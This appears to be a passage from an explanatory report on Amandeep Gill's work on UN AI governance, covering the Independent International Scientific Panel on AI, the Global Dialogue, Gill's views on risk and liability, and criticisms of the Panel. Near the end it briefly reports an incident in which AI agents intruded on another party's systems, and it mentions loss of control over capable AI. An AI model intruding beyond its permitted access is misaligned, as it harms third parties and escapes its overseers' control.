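Besides agreeing on principles or a consensus treaty, willing states could negotiate a treaty in another forum where no single country has a veto. In den Bosch thought some might do so if the CCW failed. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty this way, and most countries joined it. But Russia, the United States, China and India stayed out, and several European countries have recently withdrawn because they feel threatened by Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set the standard that Guterres wants, but it might not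 bind the states developing the most advanced ones.

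## What has Gill sought for AI governance at the UN?

As the Secretary-General's envoy, Gill has wanted governments to agree on the facts about AI before they argue over rules, much as he did in the 2017 weapons talks. He has also wanted countries that develop little AI to have a say. The UN has two new bodies for these purposes, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments and others discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

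### How the two bodies came about

In October 2023, Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI that included Gill. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund for countries that lacked computing power and expertise. It did not propose an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but thought that states might need one if the risks became more serious.

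Later that month, governments at the UN's Summit of the Future adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they promised to create a scientific panel, according to the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue by resolution on 26 August 2025.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Gill's doing, because he was one of dozens of people on the Advisory Body, and member states negotiated the Compact and the resolution. His role is clearer on 4 February 2026, when he and Guterres presented 40 nominees for the Panel, 19 women and 21 men. Gill told journalists that the UN had chosen them for their expertise in AI and had also considered region and gender, according to Lennon's *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*.

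The Assembly appointed all 40 the following week. Cheney (2026) reported in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* that only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have stopped the Panel.

The Panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part in the Dialogue had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Their participation advances Gill's aim of including more countries, although attending a two-day meeting gives a country little influence over how companies elsewhere build AI.

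### How the Scientific Panel works

The Secretary-General nominates the Panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them. The current three-year term ends in February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Russian and American experts are not supposed to speak for their governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists the co-chairs as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

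Every year the Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Between annual reports, it can also publish short thematic briefs, which receive less scientific scrutiny. Its reports are meant to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do, which is difficult. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* describes a UN-backed Global AI Fund as the Panel's own proposal, and proposing a fund is close to recommending a policy.

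The annual report gives governments a common starting point at the Dialogue, but they do not have to accept its findings or act on them. The next report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Military AI seems to fall outside this work. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, dealt only with civilian uses. The Panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including health, the economy and human rights. One area includes security, but none is devoted to weapons. Gill's statements supporting the Panel are therefore weak evidence of his views on autonomous weapons.

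The Panel's findings are not Gill's either. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, said that states wanted UN staff to provide administrative support and stay out of the substance of the Panel's work. States were also unwilling to make Gill's office the Panel's secretariat, and turned to a group drawn from many UN agencies. He attributed this to UN agencies competing for money and for responsibility over AI, and sometimes lobbying governments to strengthen their own positions.

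### Gill's case for shared evidence

In an interview with Cheney in February 2026, Gill called the Panel "a good start" towards a shared understanding of AI's opportunities and risks. He said earlier work had been "ad hoc", while the Panel could report more systematically. He gave job losses as an example of something governments could foresee and prepare for. He also thought evidence could show where AI would do the most good soonest, so that governance would be "not only a brake on risk" but a way to speed up useful applications.

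Anne Bouverot, France's AI envoy, gave a clearer example at a session in Delhi that Gill helped moderate (Digital Watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026). If AI eliminates jobs, she said, governments might consider a universal basic income, but if it changes jobs, they should invest in retraining. Two governments with the same goals could therefore choose different policies if they relied on different forecasts.

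Many disputes over AI would remain even if countries agreed on the evidence. A country that is home to leading AI companies, for example, may want different rules from one that buys their products. When he presented the nominees, Gill answered that scientists from rival countries had worked together even during the Cold War.

History gives him some support. From 1976, seismologists from East and West worked together in Geneva on how to detect underground nuclear tests, and states later used that work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Gill dealt with early in his career. But the scientists had solved much of the technical problem long before states concluded the treaty in 1996, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

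Some phrases that people associate with Gill's case may not be his. Digital Watch's summary of the Delhi session attributes "We cannot govern what we do not understand" to him, but its transcript attributes the line to another moderator, the author Anil Ananthaswamy. At the same session, Guterres said governance was "not a brake on progress" but an "accelerator", four days before Cheney published a very similar remark by Gill. Gill may have been repeating the Secretary-General's speech, or his own office may have helped write it.

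He sounds more personal when he talks about countries that AI might leave behind. "We missed the first industrial revolution, the second one, the third one," he told Cheney, describing how developing countries feel. He said innovation "cannot be driven from a few geographies", and he was pleased that roughly equal numbers of the Panel's members came from richer and poorer parts of the world.

### Which risks worry him most

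In October 2026 a Russian journalist asked Gill which AI risks would be most serious over the next five to ten years. He preferred to ask which people and institutions were most vulnerable. He said arguing about timing could become like debating how many angels fit on the head of a pin. Kommersant published the interview in Russian as *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* (2026).

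Gill thought the greatest risk was that AI would deepen inequality by making some people richer and more influential while leaving many others behind. He saw this happening within countries as well as between them. He then mentioned the loss of languages and cultural diversity, followed by threats to human rights, human control and accountability. He also expected AI to disrupt jobs in the short and medium term, but believed it could improve people's lives in the long run.

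A Kommersant headline quoted Gill as saying that he does not think AI can destroy humanity by itself. A month earlier, Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Bengio, who is also more worried than Gill, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through misuse.

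Gill's phrase "by itself" does not rule out a catastrophe that people cause with AI, so he does not flatly contradict Guterres. But the two differ in emphasis, and Gill's emphasis probably reflects his own opinion.

Asking who is vulnerable is a good way to find harms that rich countries overlook, but it is less helpful for a danger that would affect everyone at once, such as losing control of a very capable system. Timing also matters more than Gill allowed. Governments need years to pass laws and train inspectors, so they have to guess when they will need them.

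Gill has been more concrete about security. In November 2026 he pointed out that high-income countries had 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents while low-income countries had six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A few countries develop the leading models, he said, but "the risk can travel anywhere". Many governments cannot test models that others have built, or deal with a serious breach.

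### Does he want binding rules?

Gill has never ruled out binding rules for AI and has criticized purely voluntary commitments. But in early 2026 he thought the world was not ready for an AI version of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

In the October interview, Gill stressed existing law. He cited the Martens clause, a principle from 1899 that protects people in war on grounds of humanity and public conscience, even where no treaty applies. In Kommersant's *Замгенсека ООН призвал к ответственности при применении ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), he said that companies should be liable for unsafe products they release and that military commanders should answer for their actions. A government can make companies liable under its own law, without a new treaty. Gill therefore seems to want binding obligations for AI companies, but he expects most of them to come from national governments for now.

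### What if clear evidence comes too late?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also noted that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that if they wait for clear evidence they may lose the chance to use it.

This is a serious objection to waiting for the science to settle, but Gill has not said that governments should wait. Bengio explained in Delhi that a scientific panel can help before then by telling governments where the evidence is strong, where scientists disagree, and where there are only clues. If the clues point to a possible catastrophe, he argued, policymakers should pay attention even without proof. He compared this to climate tipping points, which nobody can predict with confidence from past data.

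On this view, governments still need evidence before they make rules, but they can act on less of it when the possible harm is greater. Gill has not said how much evidence is enough. Without a threshold, a government that dislikes regulation can always ask for another study, as opponents of a weapons treaty could when he was chair.

The Panel has worked fast. It published its first report four months after its first meeting, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports. Most of the delay came earlier, when governments took 17 months after the Compact to appoint the Panel's members. Thematic briefs should help the Panel keep up with events. The first, issued in September 2026, was about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents intruded on another party's systems.

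### Criticisms of the Panel

In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke is mainly concerned with the balance between science and politics. Governments may ignore a panel they have no part in, but if they interfere too much, nobody will trust its science. When states negotiated the resolution, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel and more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting text was vague and did not explain how the Panel would get its rules of procedure.

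On the climate panel, by contrast, governments help choose the questions and approve the summary line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. That gives governments a reason to accept the findings, but approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. If Gill's Panel does not need such approval, it can be quicker and blunter, but governments may feel no obligation to listen.

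Other critics worry about the Panel's financial ties to technology companies. Oweke noted that four of the Panel's 40 members work primarily for big American technology firms. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

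In its preliminary report, the Panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders. But Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that naming donors does not in itself manage their influence, and that the report should also have explained how the Panel handles its members' interests.

Ties like these do not prove that anyone changed a finding. They are also hard to avoid, because industry funds so much AI research that excluding everyone with ties to it would rule out many of the people who understand the technology best. The warning that safeguards are falling behind is also unflattering to AI companies.

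Some critics think the warning could still serve those companies' interests. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the Panel's September brief treated the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. They saw the incident as a failure of corporate oversight, for which the law already has remedies such as liability. Virginia Dignum had served with Gill on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel.

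In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) made a related complaint about the preliminary report. He wrote that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, even though the report elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

These objections challenge a central part of Gill's approach, because they suggest that experts cannot settle the facts first and leave all the politics for later. Governments will look for technical fixes if experts describe an incident as a technical failure, but for someone to hold responsible if experts describe it as negligence. A panel can reduce this problem by presenting both descriptions, but it still has to choose its words. On liability, Gill's remarks to Kommersant are closer to the critics' position than to that of the brief they attacked.

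The Trump administration is openly sceptical of international rule-making and prefers to let markets guide AI, Cheney reported. The Panel makes no rules and has two American members, which partly answers that objection. But Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, pointed out that the leading developers are basically concentrated in the United States and China. The Assembly created the Panel over American objections, but it cannot make American companies share information or accept outside tests.

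### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common ways of testing AI and basic transparency requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the Panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation, and repeated his separate call for a treaty on autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

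Guterres made the proposal, but Gill had explained it publicly three days before the summit. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, describing it as a framework that countries could use to build their own ways of keeping AI safe. The summit excluded military uses of AI, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

Gill thought the moment was favourable. He noted that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017, and that 32 states had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. "We are in a good position, but action must catch up with the analysis," he said.

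A framework of this kind could help a small country test a foreign model before its hospitals or banks rely on it. It would do less to restrain the companies that build the models, unless their own governments made the framework's standards compulsory. It is also unclear how oversight could be independent and credible if developers could refuse it.

Guterres's deadline falls almost a year after he leaves office, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the framework. Twelve days before he set the deadline, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) had warned in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that his departure came at a critical moment for global AI governance.
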